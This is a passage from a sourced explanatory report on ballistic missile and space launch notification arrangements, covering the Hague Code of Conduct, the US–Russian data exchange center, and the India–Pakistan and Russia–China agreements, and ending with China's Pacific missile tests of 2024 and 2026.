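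The center would have supplemented the 1988 agreement's advance notices with reports of the ballistic missiles and space launch vehicles that each side's sensors had detected. FAS's *Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) News* describes a "near real-time, continuous flow" of information. Each country would have shared processed data rather than the raw output of its satellites. A ballistic missile report would have given the time and area of launch, the missile's general class and direction, and the expected time and area of impact.

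In 1995 such a center could have filled the gap in Russia's view of the oceans. American satellites covered almost the whole globe, so American officers could have told their Russian colleagues that no submarine had launched a Trident missile from the Atlantic or the Pacific. Podvig (2004), in *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, agreed that this kind of cooperation would probably have helped that day. He was less sure it would help in a serious crisis, when each side would have reason to doubt the other's data, because a government planning a surprise attack would be unlikely to reveal its own launches.

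He also questioned whether better warning makes nuclear forces safer. Russian officers knew their system had gaps and tended to distrust its alarms, so repairing it might make them more willing to act on a false one. Four years earlier, Forden and colleagues, including Podvig, had stressed the opposite danger, that without working satellites Russian leaders could not reassure themselves that an alarm was false. Both arguments are plausible, but they support opposite conclusions about whether to help Russia build new sensors. A shared center would have carried less of the risk Podvig described, because it would have given Russian officers another source to check alarms against without making their own system look more reliable.

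On December 16, 2000, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov signed a second memorandum, on launch notices. The Acronym Institute's *US-Russia MOU on Missile Launches* (2000) reproduces a Russian factsheet on the new system. The factsheet says the system would cover launches "being prepared or already made" and supplement the existing procedure. It would include space launch vehicles, and other states could join. The Moscow center would store the notices, so officers there could compare an announced launch with what the sensors had just detected. The Russian officers would still have had to pass that information to their own radar crews, the step that failed in 1995.

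### Why the center never opened

Unlike the 1987 risk reduction centers, the new center required Americans to bring equipment into Moscow, fit out a building there and work in it. On the day of the signing, the two governments issued side statements on some of the practical consequences. The *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Privileges and Immunities* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2000) gave legal protection to American staff registered with the US embassy. Another statement made each side's financial obligations depend on whether money was available.

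Taxes and liability were harder to settle. The United States wanted Russia to exempt American equipment and spending from taxes and to protect the American side from claims if something went wrong during the work, but Russia would not accept these terms. Similar liability disputes held up other American-funded projects in Russia in the same years.

These are small obstacles compared with the risk of accidental nuclear war, and two governments that badly wanted the center could probably have found a way around them. Podvig observed in 2004 that Washington and Moscow had lost much of their incentive to conclude arms control agreements because they no longer saw each other as Cold War adversaries. When relations later worsened, the center became more useful, but it was also harder for the two governments to agree on a shared building.

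In 2007 Putin returned to the idea, proposing data exchange centers in Moscow and Brussels as part of an offer to cooperate on missile defense, but Russia and the United States still disagreed over American plans for interceptors in Europe. In July 2009 Presidents Obama and Medvedev promised to redouble efforts to open the Moscow center and make it the basis of a multilateral notification system. The original memorandum ran for ten years, with five-year extensions if both sides agreed (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2000). The first term ended in June 2010 with no center in operation. NATO and Russia then discussed sharing missile-warning data as part of wider talks on missile defense, but those talks stalled, and NATO suspended practical cooperation after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

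## The Hague Code of Conduct and its pre-launch notices

The United States and Russia hoped to build a multilateral notification system around their shared center, but it never opened. A looser system began on November 25, 2002, when 93 states launched the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation at a conference in The Hague. Its subscribing states, or members, promise to tell each other before they launch ballistic missiles or space rockets. The Code's main purpose is to slow the spread of missiles that can carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and launch notices are one of several measures for doing so.

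### From export controls to a code

The Code grew out of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of governments that have coordinated their controls on missile exports since 1987. *Origins and Development of the Hague Code of Conduct* (Van Diepen, 2022) credits these controls with helping to end Argentina's Condor missile program and stall Libya's. But they did little to restrain North Korea, which could build and sell its own missiles. It had copied Soviet Scud missiles and was selling the means of making them to Egypt, Iran, Pakistan and Syria. In August 1998 it fired a Taepo Dong-1 rocket over Japan.

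Governments had already considered stronger measures. In the mid-1990s Canada proposed a global ban on medium-range missiles, but no other MTCR member supported the idea and Canada withdrew it. In June 1999 President Yeltsin proposed a global control system for missiles as an alternative to missile defense. European governments suggested launch notices and verification measures, and Britain proposed a politically binding code of conduct. The United States had considered such ideas unrealistic, but around mid-1999 it stopped opposing them and began working with the Europeans to combine them, using the British proposal as the framework.

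MTCR members agreed on a first draft in October 2000 and a fuller one in September 2001. They then handed the text to France so that other states could join the negotiations. Eighty-six countries met in Paris in February 2002 and 96 in Madrid in June. The countries disagreed about whether to ban military ballistic missiles altogether, whether to include cruise missiles, and how to protect access to space without helping anyone build missiles. They also weakened an early plan to reward countries that gave up missiles, because a state with a suspect program might have joined to collect the reward. Denmark settled the final text in five months of consultations and invited the states that accepted it to The Hague. About 85 came, and eight more subscribed without attending.

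### Why the Code is not a treaty

Van Diepen, who oversaw missile nonproliferation policy at the US State Department in those years, explains that a treaty would have needed formal verification, which is hard to negotiate, and then ratification by each country's parliament or government. The drafters feared that treaty talks would drag on and that opponents of export controls would use them to weaken the MTCR. The politically binding code took three years from MTCR members' first serious discussion to the conference in The Hague.

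The drafters also wanted a text that every state could accept, whether or not it had missiles, so the Code neither prohibits missiles nor endorses them. States that relied on missiles for their defense would have rejected a ban, and endorsing missiles would have encouraged other states to acquire them.

The Code has no secretariat either. *Hague Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (HCOC)*, a 2008 US State Department page, explains that the members administer it collectively. Austria serves as "Immediate Central Contact", which means it collects and distributes members' documents and receives new subscriptions. The chair changes every year, and the members usually meet once a year in Vienna, where they make all decisions by consensus. A state joins by sending a diplomatic note to the Austrian Foreign Ministry and pays nothing. This arrangement is cheap and quick to set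 up, but any member can block a change to it.

### What a subscribing state promises

Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *Key documents about the HCoC* (2021) reproduces the Code, which fits on a few pages. Its main commitments are:

- **Restraint.** Members are to exercise "maximum possible restraint" in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction, and to reduce their holdings where possible. They also promise not to help missile programs in countries that may be acquiring such weapons in breach of their treaty obligations.
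- **Space treaties.** Members are to ratify, join or "otherwise abide by" the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the 1972 convention on liability for damage caused by space objects, and the 1975 convention on registering them.
- **Annual declaration.** Each member outlines its policies on ballistic missiles and space launch vehicles and gives the number and generic class of those it launched in the previous year.
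- **Pre-launch notifications.** Members tell each other in advance about launches and test flights of ballistic missiles and space launch vehicles.

The promise of restraint sets no numerical limit, so a country could enlarge its arsenal and still claim that it had shown as much restraint as its security allowed. The annual declaration and the pre-launch notices are more concrete, but the declaration's total covers launches "as declared in conformity with" the notification procedure. A launch that a member never announced could therefore be missing from its declaration too.

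The declaration covers "policies" as well as missiles so that a country without missiles still has something to declare. The section on space rockets refers only to "expendable" ones, which made sense in 2002 but seems to leave reusable rockets out of the annual figures. The clause on launch notices does not have this restriction.

Members may also invite foreign observers to their launch sites. Norway did so in 2004 at Andøya, the launch site of the rocket that caused the 1995 alarm. Japan opened its Tanegashima Space Center to observers in 2005, and France opened its site at Kourou, French Guiana, in 2011 and 2022 (Maitre and Meyzonnade 2022, *The HCoC at Twenty*). In September 2026, a group of diplomats and space specialists visited the Hokkaido Spaceport in Japan. The Code mentions these visits only for space rockets and lets the host decide how much visitors see.

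### The fields of a notice

The Code lists four items that a notice should include. According to *The HCoC and Strategic Risk Reduction* (Maitre, 2023), the form that members fill in also has space for a Code number, for whether the notice covers one launch or several, and for additional information.

The generic class is a broad category, such as ICBM, SLBM or space launch vehicle. A warning crew can use it to estimate how large the rocket will be and how it will fly. The sender does not have to name the model, so a notice for a new ICBM's first flight can look the same as a notice for a routine test of an old model.

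The Code does not limit the length of the planned launch window. Under the 1988 US–Soviet agreement, a notice expires after four days. The Code has no similar rule, so the sender decides whether a delay calls for a new notice.

The Code does not define how precisely a government must identify the launch area. For a submarine launch, a government will probably give a large stretch of ocean, as the 1988 agreement allows.

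The planned direction lets a crew see whether a rocket is heading where the sender said it would. The 1988 agreement instead requires the coordinates of the impact area. A Code notice gives less to check, because a launch area and a direction define a line with no end point, and it also reveals less about how far a missile can fly. A notice in this form would have stated directly that Norway's 1995 rocket would fly north, but it need not have given the rocket's height.

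A government submits the form on a restricted website that Austria manages, where all members can read it. The launching state does not have to contact 144 other governments separately, and a member with no embassy there gets the same notice as a close ally. Maitre recommends that each member then pass the notice to an office that works around the clock, like the American and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, but the Code does not require this. A notice could still sit unread in a foreign ministry, as Norway's apparently did in 1995.

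### A commercial launch, from company to platform

Companies do not subscribe to the Code, so when a private company launches a satellite, a government has to obtain the details and send the notice. The Outer Space Treaty provides a basis for this by making states responsible for their private companies' space activities and requiring them to authorize and supervise those activities. Governments generally do this by licensing launches. In the United States, for example, a company needs a license from the FAA, which asks for the planned flight path.

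On September 5, 2026, Isar Aerospace became the first European commercial space company to put satellites into orbit, according to the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique. Suppose another German company plans to launch a small satellite from Andøya in April 2027. The company applies for permission in Norway and submits its rocket's design, schedule and flight path, which the authorities need anyway to judge the danger to people below. The range then agrees on a launch window with the company and air traffic controllers. The licensing office sends a few of these details to the Norwegian Foreign Ministry, where an official enters them on the Austrian platform.

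| Field | Where the government gets it | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Generic class | License application | Space launch vehicle |
| Launch window | Schedule agreed with the range | April 12–18, 2027, 10:00–14:00 UTC each day |
| Launch area | The range | Andøya, Norway |
| Planned direction | Flight path in the safety analysis | North-northwest |
| Single or multiple launches | Schedule | Single |
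| Additional information | The company, if the government wants to add something | First stage falls in the Norwegian Sea |

The company can give this notice without revealing trade secrets. It does not have to disclose its customer, its price, the satellite's purpose or the design of its engines. The Code also makes the annual declaration on space rockets subject to "commercial and economic confidentiality principles".

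The example has two weak points. First, if bad weather on April 18 pushes the launch to April 21, the ministry will know only if someone tells it, so the license should require the company to report delays at once. Second, the Code refers to members' notices on "their" launches without saying how to decide whose launch it is. Norway is the obvious sender because it controls the range, but the company is based in Germany. Two notices would do no harm, but each government might assume the other has sent one.

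### What the Code leaves open

The Code encourages early notices but, unlike the 1988 agreement, sets no deadline, so a member that gave an hour's warning could say it had complied.

Members also disagree about which rockets to announce. Maitre reports that some leave out missiles with a range of less than 500 km, and that members differ in how they treat sounding rockets. The inconsistency over sounding rockets matters because one caused the 1995 alarm. Maitre recommends that members specify exactly what a notice must cover and use broad definitions.

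The Code does not cover cruise missiles, which fly through the atmosphere under power like small aircraft, even though some can carry nuclear weapons. A deliberate test could look like an attack, which is a better argument for including them than the example Maitre uses to show the danger, the Indian BrahMos cruise missile that landed in Pakistan in 2022. India fired that missile by mistake, and no government can announce an accident in advance. Maitre concedes that it may not make sense to announce every launch and suggests covering only some systems. Brockmann, in *Arms control, non-proliferation and use of missiles*, found no sign in 2023 that members were moving closer to agreement on this.

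The Code has no inspections or penalties, as NTI's *Hague Code of Conduct (HCOC)* points out. Members can raise a doubtful case with each other directly or at the annual meeting, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2019). Members without warning satellites may never learn of an unannounced launch.

Only members can read the notices and declarations. This probably makes governments more willing to share them, but it also shields a member that stops sharing from public scrutiny. When Russia stopped sending notices in 2008, it made no public announcement, and the news came out because foreign officials confirmed it to reporters.

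### Membership and declarations

The Code had 128 members by February 2008 and 143 by 2020. São Tomé and Príncipe joined in August 2023 and Qatar in March 2024, which brought the total to 145, where it still stood in August 2026. Brockmann's count by region, made before Qatar joined, shows how unevenly the members are spread:

| Region | Members | States in region | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 48 | 48 | 100% |
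| Africa | 42 | 53 | 79% |
| Americas | 23 | 35 | 66% |
| Asia and Oceania | 28 | 44 | 64% |
| Middle East | 3 | 15 | 20% |

In 2005 about a third of members filed the annual declaration. Maitre and Meyzonnade report that the share rose above two thirds within a few years, after the members introduced a "Nil Form", a simplified declaration meant mainly for states with nothing to report, so much of the increase came from countries without missiles. Maitre and Meyzonnade call the record of members that do have missiles or space rockets "perfectly satisfactory", but outsiders cannot check this because the declarations are confidential.

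For the same reason, outsiders cannot count the notices members send each year. The number of space launches gives a rough sense of scale. Machi, in *BryceTech*, reports 325 orbital launches worldwide in 2025, a quarter more than in 2024. That figure includes launches by China, which is not a member, and leaves out missile tests and sounding rockets, so it cannot replace a count of notices.

### When the United States and Russia withheld notices

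The United States subscribed in 2002 but sent no launch notices through the Code for more than seven years. According to Arms Control Today's *Russia Halts Missile Launch Notices*, Washington had said on joining that it would begin once the planned US–Russian notification system was working as part of the Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. The center never opened, so this condition was never met. Washington filed its annual declarations and continued to notify Moscow, but not the other members, of ICBM and SLBM tests under the 1988 agreement.

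Russia began sending notices in 2004 and stopped on January 1, 2008. Foreign officials told Arms Control Today that Russia gave two main reasons: some members, presumably the United States above all, were not sending notices, and members had rejected a Russian proposal to make the notices and annual declarations more optional. Russia argued that this change would attract countries such as China, India and Iran. Both complaints concerned the same imbalance. Russia was carrying out a duty that its main rival was not, and either full American participation or a weaker rule would have ended that.

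In May 2010 the United States changed course. In a note to the other members, quoted in Fox News' *US agrees to notify other nations before launching ballistic missiles, satellites*, it promised notices for commercial and NASA space launches and for "the majority" of ICBM and SLBM launches. It did not say which missile launches it would leave out, and it did not list military satellites among the space launches. Collina (2010), in *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification*, reported that the step was meant to encourage Russia to resume its own notices. The offer fit the Obama administration's wider policy toward Russia, which then included trying to revive the Moscow data center.

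The Code's confidentiality makes it hard to tell from public evidence when Russia resumed. By August 2026, nonproliferation.eu described both countries as fulfilling "their HCoC obligations" as well as their bilateral ones.

This history suggests that a politically binding promise is easy to suspend. Russia did not give 12 months' notice or leave the Code, and it expected to keep filing its annual declaration. But the Code survived nearly two and a half years in which neither of the largest missile powers sent notices through it. Arms Control Today's sources said France, Japan, Norway, Ukraine and the United Kingdom had sent notices, and expected such states to continue.

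### India's entry and the states outside

India subscribed to the Code in June 2016, the same month it joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). It already had long-range missiles and a large space program, so it added far more launches to the system than most new members do. India had attended the Madrid talks in 2002 and then stayed out for 14 years, which suggests that a state that refuses to join may later change its mind.

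China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined the Code. Neither has Brazil, which gave up military ballistic missiles in 1995 but has worked on space rockets. China says the Code does not bind it. Iran objects that the Code was negotiated outside the United Nations without involving all interested countries. NTI reports that Iran cast the only vote against UN resolutions supporting the Code in 2008 and 2010.

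Iran's complaint is partly fair. MTCR members wrote the first draft and, in Van Diepen's words, "held the pen" until enough states had agreed. But Iran took an active part in the Paris meeting and then decided at the last minute not to go to Madrid, so it gave up some influence. States building missiles also have a simpler reason to stay out, since subscribing would mean promising "maximum possible restraint".

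Rivalry in the Middle East probably makes joining even harder, because a government that announced its tests would be informing neighbors that might not announce theirs. The Code has much more support elsewhere. The UN General Assembly backed it by 176 votes to 1 in 2020 and by 167 to 2 in 2022, so many countries that haven't joined are willing to vote for it.

### The 2026 meeting and EU funding

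Members have found it harder to agree on public statements since Russia invaded Ukraine. They could not agree on one in 2022 or 2023, and Brockmann reports that in 2023 at least one state, believed to be Russia, blocked even a summary by the chair.

The 25th annual meeting, in Vienna on May 28–29, 2026, went better. Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *Jordan takes over the Chairmanship of the HCoC* (2026) reports that members adopted a press release expressing deep concern about the spread and use of ballistic missile technology "in multiple conflicts". Jordan succeeded Uruguay as chair. For the first time, the past, present and next chairs formed a group of three, which may help a body without permanent staff continue its work from year to year.

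The meeting did not end the quarrels. The EEAS's *EU Statement at the 25th Annual Regular Meeting of the Hague Code* (2026) condemned Russia's missile attacks on Ukraine, including its use of the Oreshnik, a ballistic missile that can carry nuclear warheads. Read literally, the Code's clause on "launches and test flights" covers missiles fired in war, but launch notices are of no use in such attacks because an attacker is unlikely to announce a strike to the country it is about to hit.

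The European Union also pays for much of the effort to promote the Code. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision in support of the Hague Code of Conduct* (2025), adopted on December 15 as Decision 2025/2598, is the sixth such decision since 2008. It sets aside €1,099,446.40 for a 36-month project. The money goes to the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique, a French research institute, for seminars, expert visits and research papers. The institute also runs nonproliferation.eu and published the work of Maitre, Meyzonnade and Van Diepen cited above. It knows the Code unusually well, but its more favorable judgments call for caution because the European Union pays it to win support for the Code.

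### A launch code whose members mostly have no missiles

Most of the Code's 145 members have never launched a long-range missile or a satellite, so the Code covers less of the world's rocket activity than its membership suggests. Regular notices from China would do more to prevent a false alarm than detailed declarations from every small island state. NTI concludes that the Code "does not represent an effective and verifiable regime against ballistic missiles".

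The Code's supporters answer that countries without missiles help establish what responsible behavior looks like. The institute's *Welcome Package for Outreach Events* argues that even these countries send a political signal by joining.

 

There is some evidence for this. When 41 states appealed for launch notices in August 2026, they copied the four items they wanted in a notice almost word for word from the Code. But such a norm has little force against a government that has never accepted it.

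Membership is also useful to countries without missiles. Kiribati, Tonga and the Marshall Islands are members, and none has satellites that could detect a launch. Through the platform they can learn that another member plans to fire a rocket in their direction, but they have to rely on public warnings to ships and aircraft to find out where it will come down.

Some members without rockets later acquire them. New Zealand subscribed in 2002, and Rocket Lab first launched its orbital rocket, Electron, from there in 2017. Because New Zealand was already a member, its government could announce the launch to every other member without negotiating a new agreement.

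## Launch notification between India and Pakistan and between Russia and China

Pakistan and China do not belong to the Hague Code, but Pakistan exchanges launch notices with India under an agreement signed in 2005, and China exchanges them with Russia under one signed in 2009.

### From Lahore to the 2005 agreement

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In February 1999 they signed a memorandum in Lahore that provided for advance notice of ballistic missile flight tests. Later that year they fought at Kargil, in Kashmir, and in 2001–2002 their armies faced each other in a long standoff. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) reports that Pakistan responded to an Indian deployment during the standoff by testing three ballistic missiles in quick succession, which alarmed India and prompted intense diplomatic activity in Western capitals.

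In March 2003 Pakistan complained that India had tested a Prithvi missile without the notice promised at Lahore. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Pakistan had told India only the day before about a planned test of its own. India proposed a detailed agreement in 2004, and the two governments signed it in Islamabad on October 3, 2005. India tested two air defense missiles the same day, but Dawn pointed out that the agreement does not cover them.

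### What the 2005 text requires

The *Agreement Between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, whose signed text India's Ministry of External Affairs has published, covers flight tests of "any land or sea launched, surface-to-surface ballistic missile", with no minimum range. The testing country must choose a five-day launch window and give notice at least three days before it opens. It sends the notice through the two countries' foreign ministries and high commissions (the embassies Commonwealth countries keep in each other's capitals). The agreement does not specify how the notice should reach the military.

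The standard notice has blanks only for the names of the two governments and the first and last dates of the launch window. The rest is a fixed statement that the launch site, impact area and flight path comply with the agreement. The sender does not have to name the missile, the site or the direction of flight. The other side has to get the locations from public warnings to aircraft and ships. The agreement also requires these warnings but sets no deadline for them.

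The agreement also restricts where tests may take place. Launch sites and planned flight paths must be at least 40 km from the border and the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and planned impact areas must be at least 75 km away. A missile heading for the border is therefore either off course or in breach of the agreement, even if the country gave notice of the test. This check is useful because missiles from either country can reach the other within minutes.

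Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Miscalculation* that a government could hide the start of an attack among announced tests, because one notice can cover several launches within the launch window. The distance rules reduce this danger because an attacking missile would have to cross the border, but by then the other side would have little time to respond.

The agreement took effect on signature and renews automatically every five years. Either side can leave with six months' written notice. The governments are to review it at least once a year, and they must keep launch notifications confidential unless they agree otherwise.

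### How India and Pakistan have kept it

The Stimson Center reports that both governments usually give notice. Public disputes have concerned particular tests. In 2016 India tested a submarine-launched missile without telling Pakistan. The Stimson Center counts this as a gap in implementation, but Alberque and colleagues read the agreement as excluding such missiles unless they are tested on land or from a surfaced submarine. The text supports either reading, because a missile fired underwater is "sea launched" but arguably not "surface-to-surface". The two sides have also disagreed about whether short-range missiles require notice, though the text does not exempt them.

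Pakistan made a clearer allegation after March 11, 2024, when India tested an Agni-5 missile able to carry several warheads. *Pakistan accuses India of violating accord with Agni-5 test* (Yousaf, 2024) reports that Pakistan's Foreign Office acknowledged that India had given notice but said it came less than three days ahead. If that is right, India broke the rule on lead time, though Pakistan still knew about the test beforehand.

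Neither country tested missiles right after the 2008 Mumbai attacks or the 2019 crisis over an Indian airstrike at Balakot, in Pakistan. The Stimson Center warns against crediting the agreement for this restraint, and events in 2025 support the warning. On April 22, gunmen killed civilians in Indian-held Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan. On May 3, Pakistan fired an improved Abdali ballistic missile with a range of 450 km. Dawn's *Pakistan tests enhanced version of Abdali missile* (2025) describes the launch as part of Pakistan's nuclear signaling and mentions no notice to India. Even if Pakistan gave notice, India would have seen the test as a threat.

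The Indian outlet News Arena India, citing unnamed sources, reported that Pakistan had issued an airspace warning on April 23 with less than 24 hours' notice. This doesn't show that Pakistan breached the agreement, because it might have sent India a separate notice earlier, and airspace warnings also cover weapons outside the agreement.

India and Pakistan fought from May 7 to May 10. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) calls the conflict the most significant crisis between the two countries in several decades. Both sides fired missiles, but the agreement covers only flight tests, so neither had to give notice of its strikes.

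After the April attack, India put in abeyance the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the rivers the two countries share, but the missile agreement appears to have survived. It came up for automatic renewal in October 2025, and nonproliferation.eu still described it as operational in August 2026.

According to Chatham House's *An imminent Indian ballistic missile test highlights escalation risks* (2025), India issued four airspace warnings in December 2025 for its next major submarine missile test. The warnings changed the length of the danger zone from 3,500 km to 1,000 km and then to 3,550 km, and moved the test to December 22–24. Ada Derana's *India tests K-4 missile, with 3,500-km range, from nuclear-powered submarine* (2025) reported that India fired a K-4 missile from a submarine in the Bay of Bengal on December 23. The public could follow these changes but could not tell whether India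 had also notified Pakistan or thought it had to.

### The accidental launch of March 2022

On March 9, 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 km into Pakistani airspace and landed at Mian Channu. India publicly acknowledged the accident about two days later. According to Alberque and colleagues, some Pakistani leaders still believe that India fired the missile deliberately, as a provocation or a test.

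The 2005 agreement did not apply, because the BrahMos is a cruise missile and India had not planned a test. The Stimson Center argues that if the agreement had covered cruise missiles, Pakistan could have been better prepared. But if India had routinely announced its cruise missile tests, an unannounced launch might have looked more like an attack.

Pakistan needed a telephone call from India once the missile was in the air. The two armies' directors of military operations have had a hotline since 1971, and in February 2021 they promised again to use it for "any unforeseen situation or misunderstanding". India did not use it in March 2022, nor did its foreign secretary call on a separate line meant for reducing nuclear risks. The two countries' 2007 agreement on nuclear weapons accidents did not apply because the missile carried no nuclear warhead.

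The accident did not become a crisis. According to another Stimson Center analysis, a ceasefire in Kashmir was holding, and Pakistan's military spokesman said the missile was certainly unarmed and left it to India to explain what had happened. India expressed regret, held an inquiry and dismissed the air force officers involved.

India dealt with the accident on its own, so it had little reason to negotiate a new rule with Pakistan. It had also kept diplomatic contact with Pakistan to a minimum since 2019. India presents its cruise missiles as conventional weapons, while Pakistan has nuclear-capable ones. From India's point of view, adding cruise missiles to an agreement about nuclear risk would blur that distinction. The agreement could state that a notice implies nothing about the warhead, but only if the two governments were willing to negotiate. In May 2026, Alberque and colleagues still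 listed all cruise missiles among the agreement's exclusions.

### What Russia and China agreed

Russia and China signed their agreement in Beijing on October 13, 2009, and it took effect in December 2010. They had already agreed in 1994 to tell each other about sea areas made temporarily dangerous by missile tests or other military activities. But Russia still worried about China's secrecy over its missile program, because most Chinese ICBM tests flew north or northeast, toward Russian territory. In April 2008 President Putin told President Bush that Russia's foreign minister was working hard on a launch notification agreement with China.

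The 2009 agreement covers different launches from the Indian–Pakistani one and requires a fuller notice:

| Term | India–Pakistan, 2005 | Russia–China, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | Surface-to-surface, any range, flight tests only | Range above 2,000 km, in listed directions only |
| Space launch vehicles | Not covered | All launches |
| Lead time | At least three days before the window opens | Between 24 hours and 30 days before launch |
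| Period covered by a notice | Five days | 14 days |
| Content | Dates and a promise to respect the distance rules | Category, launch area, date and time, plus impact area for a missile or compass bearing for a space rocket |
| After the launch | Nothing further | A second notice within 48 hours |

China must notify Russia of missiles it launches toward the west, northwest, north or northeast, and Russia must notify China of those it launches toward the east, northeast, south or southeast. China therefore does not have to notify Russia of a missile it fires east or southeast over the Pacific. This made sense when only a missile flying toward the other country seemed dangerous. But in 2021 China tested a weapon that travels partway around the Earth in orbit, and Alberque and colleagues point out that such a weapon could hit Russia even if China launched it away from Russia.

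The agreement has special rules for missiles launched within an hour of each other, since a salvo looks more like an attack than a single test does. The launching country can announce them in one notice or separately. It also sends a notice after the launch, so that the other side's crews know they can stop expecting a missile.

According to Alberque and colleagues, each government may also withhold advance notice of one covered missile launch during the first five years, and of two a year after that. This lets either side keep an especially sensitive test secret without breaking the agreement, but the other side can't assume that an unannounced missile is hostile or that an announced test is the only one under way.

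### Extension and use

The Russian and Chinese defense ministers signed a ten-year extension of their launch notification agreement by video link on December 15, 2020, one day before it would have expired, according to China's State Council. TASS reported that Russia's lower house ratified the extension in October 2021. The agreement now runs until December 16, 2030.

Almost everything known about the agreement's use comes from the two governments. Russia's Foreign Ministry said in 2020 that the agreement had "proven to be efficient", according to TASS. A Chinese spokesman said in 2021 that the extension showed the high level of the two countries' partnership, according to CGTN. Neither statement includes how many notices the countries had exchanged or whether any had arrived late. The extension is better evidence that both sides found the agreement acceptable, since they could have let it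 lapse, but it could also have been an easy gesture of friendship.

### Why China accepted this duty but not the Hague Code

China objects that established missile powers wrote the Code without properly considering developing countries, and says the United Nations should handle such rules. This objection doesn't apply to an agreement that China negotiated for itself with one partner. But the bilateral agreement also commits China to much less. China notifies only Russia, can leave out many of its missile tests, and makes no promise of restraint.

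Under the Code, China would have to announce its launches to the United States, Japan and India as well. Alberque and colleagues suggest that China avoids a notification agreement with the United States partly because American intelligence could learn from the notices when to watch. They add that China may not want to draw attention to how many tests it conducts. In 2021 it tested more ballistic missiles than the rest of the world combined.

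The agreement with Russia also suited China politically. China has rejected an American proposal for rules on incidents at sea, modeled on the US–Soviet ones, saying such rules imply hostility. The preamble of the 2009 agreement mentions trust but not nuclear war. Chinascope's *National Defense University Professor* summarizes a commentary in which a professor at China's National Defense University presented the agreement as a result of strategic trust between the two countries.

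It is unclear whether trust or the direction of China's missile tests mattered more to its agreement with Russia. Russia had both friendly relations with China and a practical reason to ask for notices. China has no such agreement with India or the United States, but it has poor relations with both and does not usually test missiles toward either.

### Rivals, partners and the public record

India and Pakistan have fought several wars and still notify each other of missile launches, so trust is not a precondition. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, but Russia and China had settled most of their border disputes before they signed their agreement in 2009. The India-Pakistan agreement is stricter in some respects. It requires a longer minimum lead time, sets minimum distances from the border and has no provision for withholding notices. The Russia-China agreement calls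 for more informative notices but gives each side more freedom to withhold them.

Both agreements require notice of only a few kinds of launches, chosen according to what each pair of countries feared. India and Pakistan are close enough for short-range missiles to matter, so they set no minimum range. Russia mainly wanted to know about long-range missiles launched in its direction. Neither agreement covers cruise missiles. China must notify Russia of space launches, but India does not have to notify Pakistan of its own.

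Both agreements also keep the notices confidential, so outsiders learn of a possible breach mainly when one side complains. India and Pakistan have reason to embarrass each other in public, while Russia and China have reason to praise their partnership. The lack of public complaints between Russia and China is therefore weak evidence that they comply better than India and Pakistan. Even if outsiders learned that China had not given notice of a test, the agreement might not have required it to.

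## China's Pacific missile tests of 2024 and 2026

China fired an intercontinental ballistic missile into the Pacific on September 25, 2024, and a long-range submarine-launched ballistic missile on July 6, 2026. No agreement required China to notify other governments of either launch, because it does not belong to the Hague Code and its notification agreement with Russia does not cover missiles that fly southeast. China notified several governments anyway. The United States welcomed the first notice but condemned the second.

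### The ICBM test of September 2024

China launched the ICBM from Hainan, an island off its south coast. The missile carried a dummy warhead about 11,500 km and dropped it near French Polynesia's exclusive economic zone, north of Tahiti, as Kuramitsu reported in *China Conducts Rare ICBM Test Over Pacific* (2024). China had not fired an ICBM into international waters since 1980. It normally tests over its own territory, where the US Defense Department counted roughly 135 ballistic missile tests in 2021. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists said the ocean flight let China rehearse "a full attack profile".

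China said it had notified "relevant countries". Kuramitsu lists the United States, Australia, France and New Zealand. *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification* (Rodgers, Lin and Li, 2026) adds Japan and says all five had less than 24 hours' notice. But Japan said at the time that it had received no notice, according to The Standard's *China fires intercontinental missile into Pacific in rare test*. Perhaps Japan saw a public warning to ships and did not count it as notice to its government.

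On the day of the launch, Pentagon spokesperson Sabrina Singh confirmed that the United States had received "some advance notice". She called this "a good thing" and a step in the right direction that reduced the risk of misperception, but did not say how many hours' notice China had given or what the notice contained. The United States had been pressing China for years to be more open about its nuclear forces, so even a short notice looked like progress. Rodgers and colleagues write that all five governments later criticized how China had handled the notices. The United States still had time to send an RC-135 Cobra Ball, an aircraft that collects optical and electronic data on missiles, to watch the flight.

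French Polynesia's president, Moetai Brotherson, was disappointed that nobody had told the territory a missile was coming toward its waters. France had received notice but may not have passed it on, much as officials in Moscow failed to pass on Norway's notice in 1995. Kiribati said it did not welcome the test.

### The submarine test of July 2026

At 12:01 p.m. Beijing time on July 6, 2026, a Chinese nuclear-powered submarine in the South China Sea fired a missile with a dummy warhead toward the South Pacific. Rodgers and colleagues estimate that the missile flew roughly 7,300 km and probably crossed parts of the Philippines. China had never before fired a submarine-launched missile into open international waters.

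The missile was either a JL-2, which the Chinese navy has had for a decade, or the newer JL-3, which can fly more than 10,000 km. China did not say which, and its photographs are inconclusive. A Taiwanese intelligence official said that it was a JL-2 and that the submarine had surfaced to fire it.

Outside accounts differ on where the warhead landed. Liang (2026), in *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific*, places it between Kiribati and Tuvalu, while Taiwanese sources cited by nonproliferation.eu place it about 300 km east of Tonga. Liang's location fits the reported distance better, since a point east of Tonga is roughly 9,000 km from the South China Sea.

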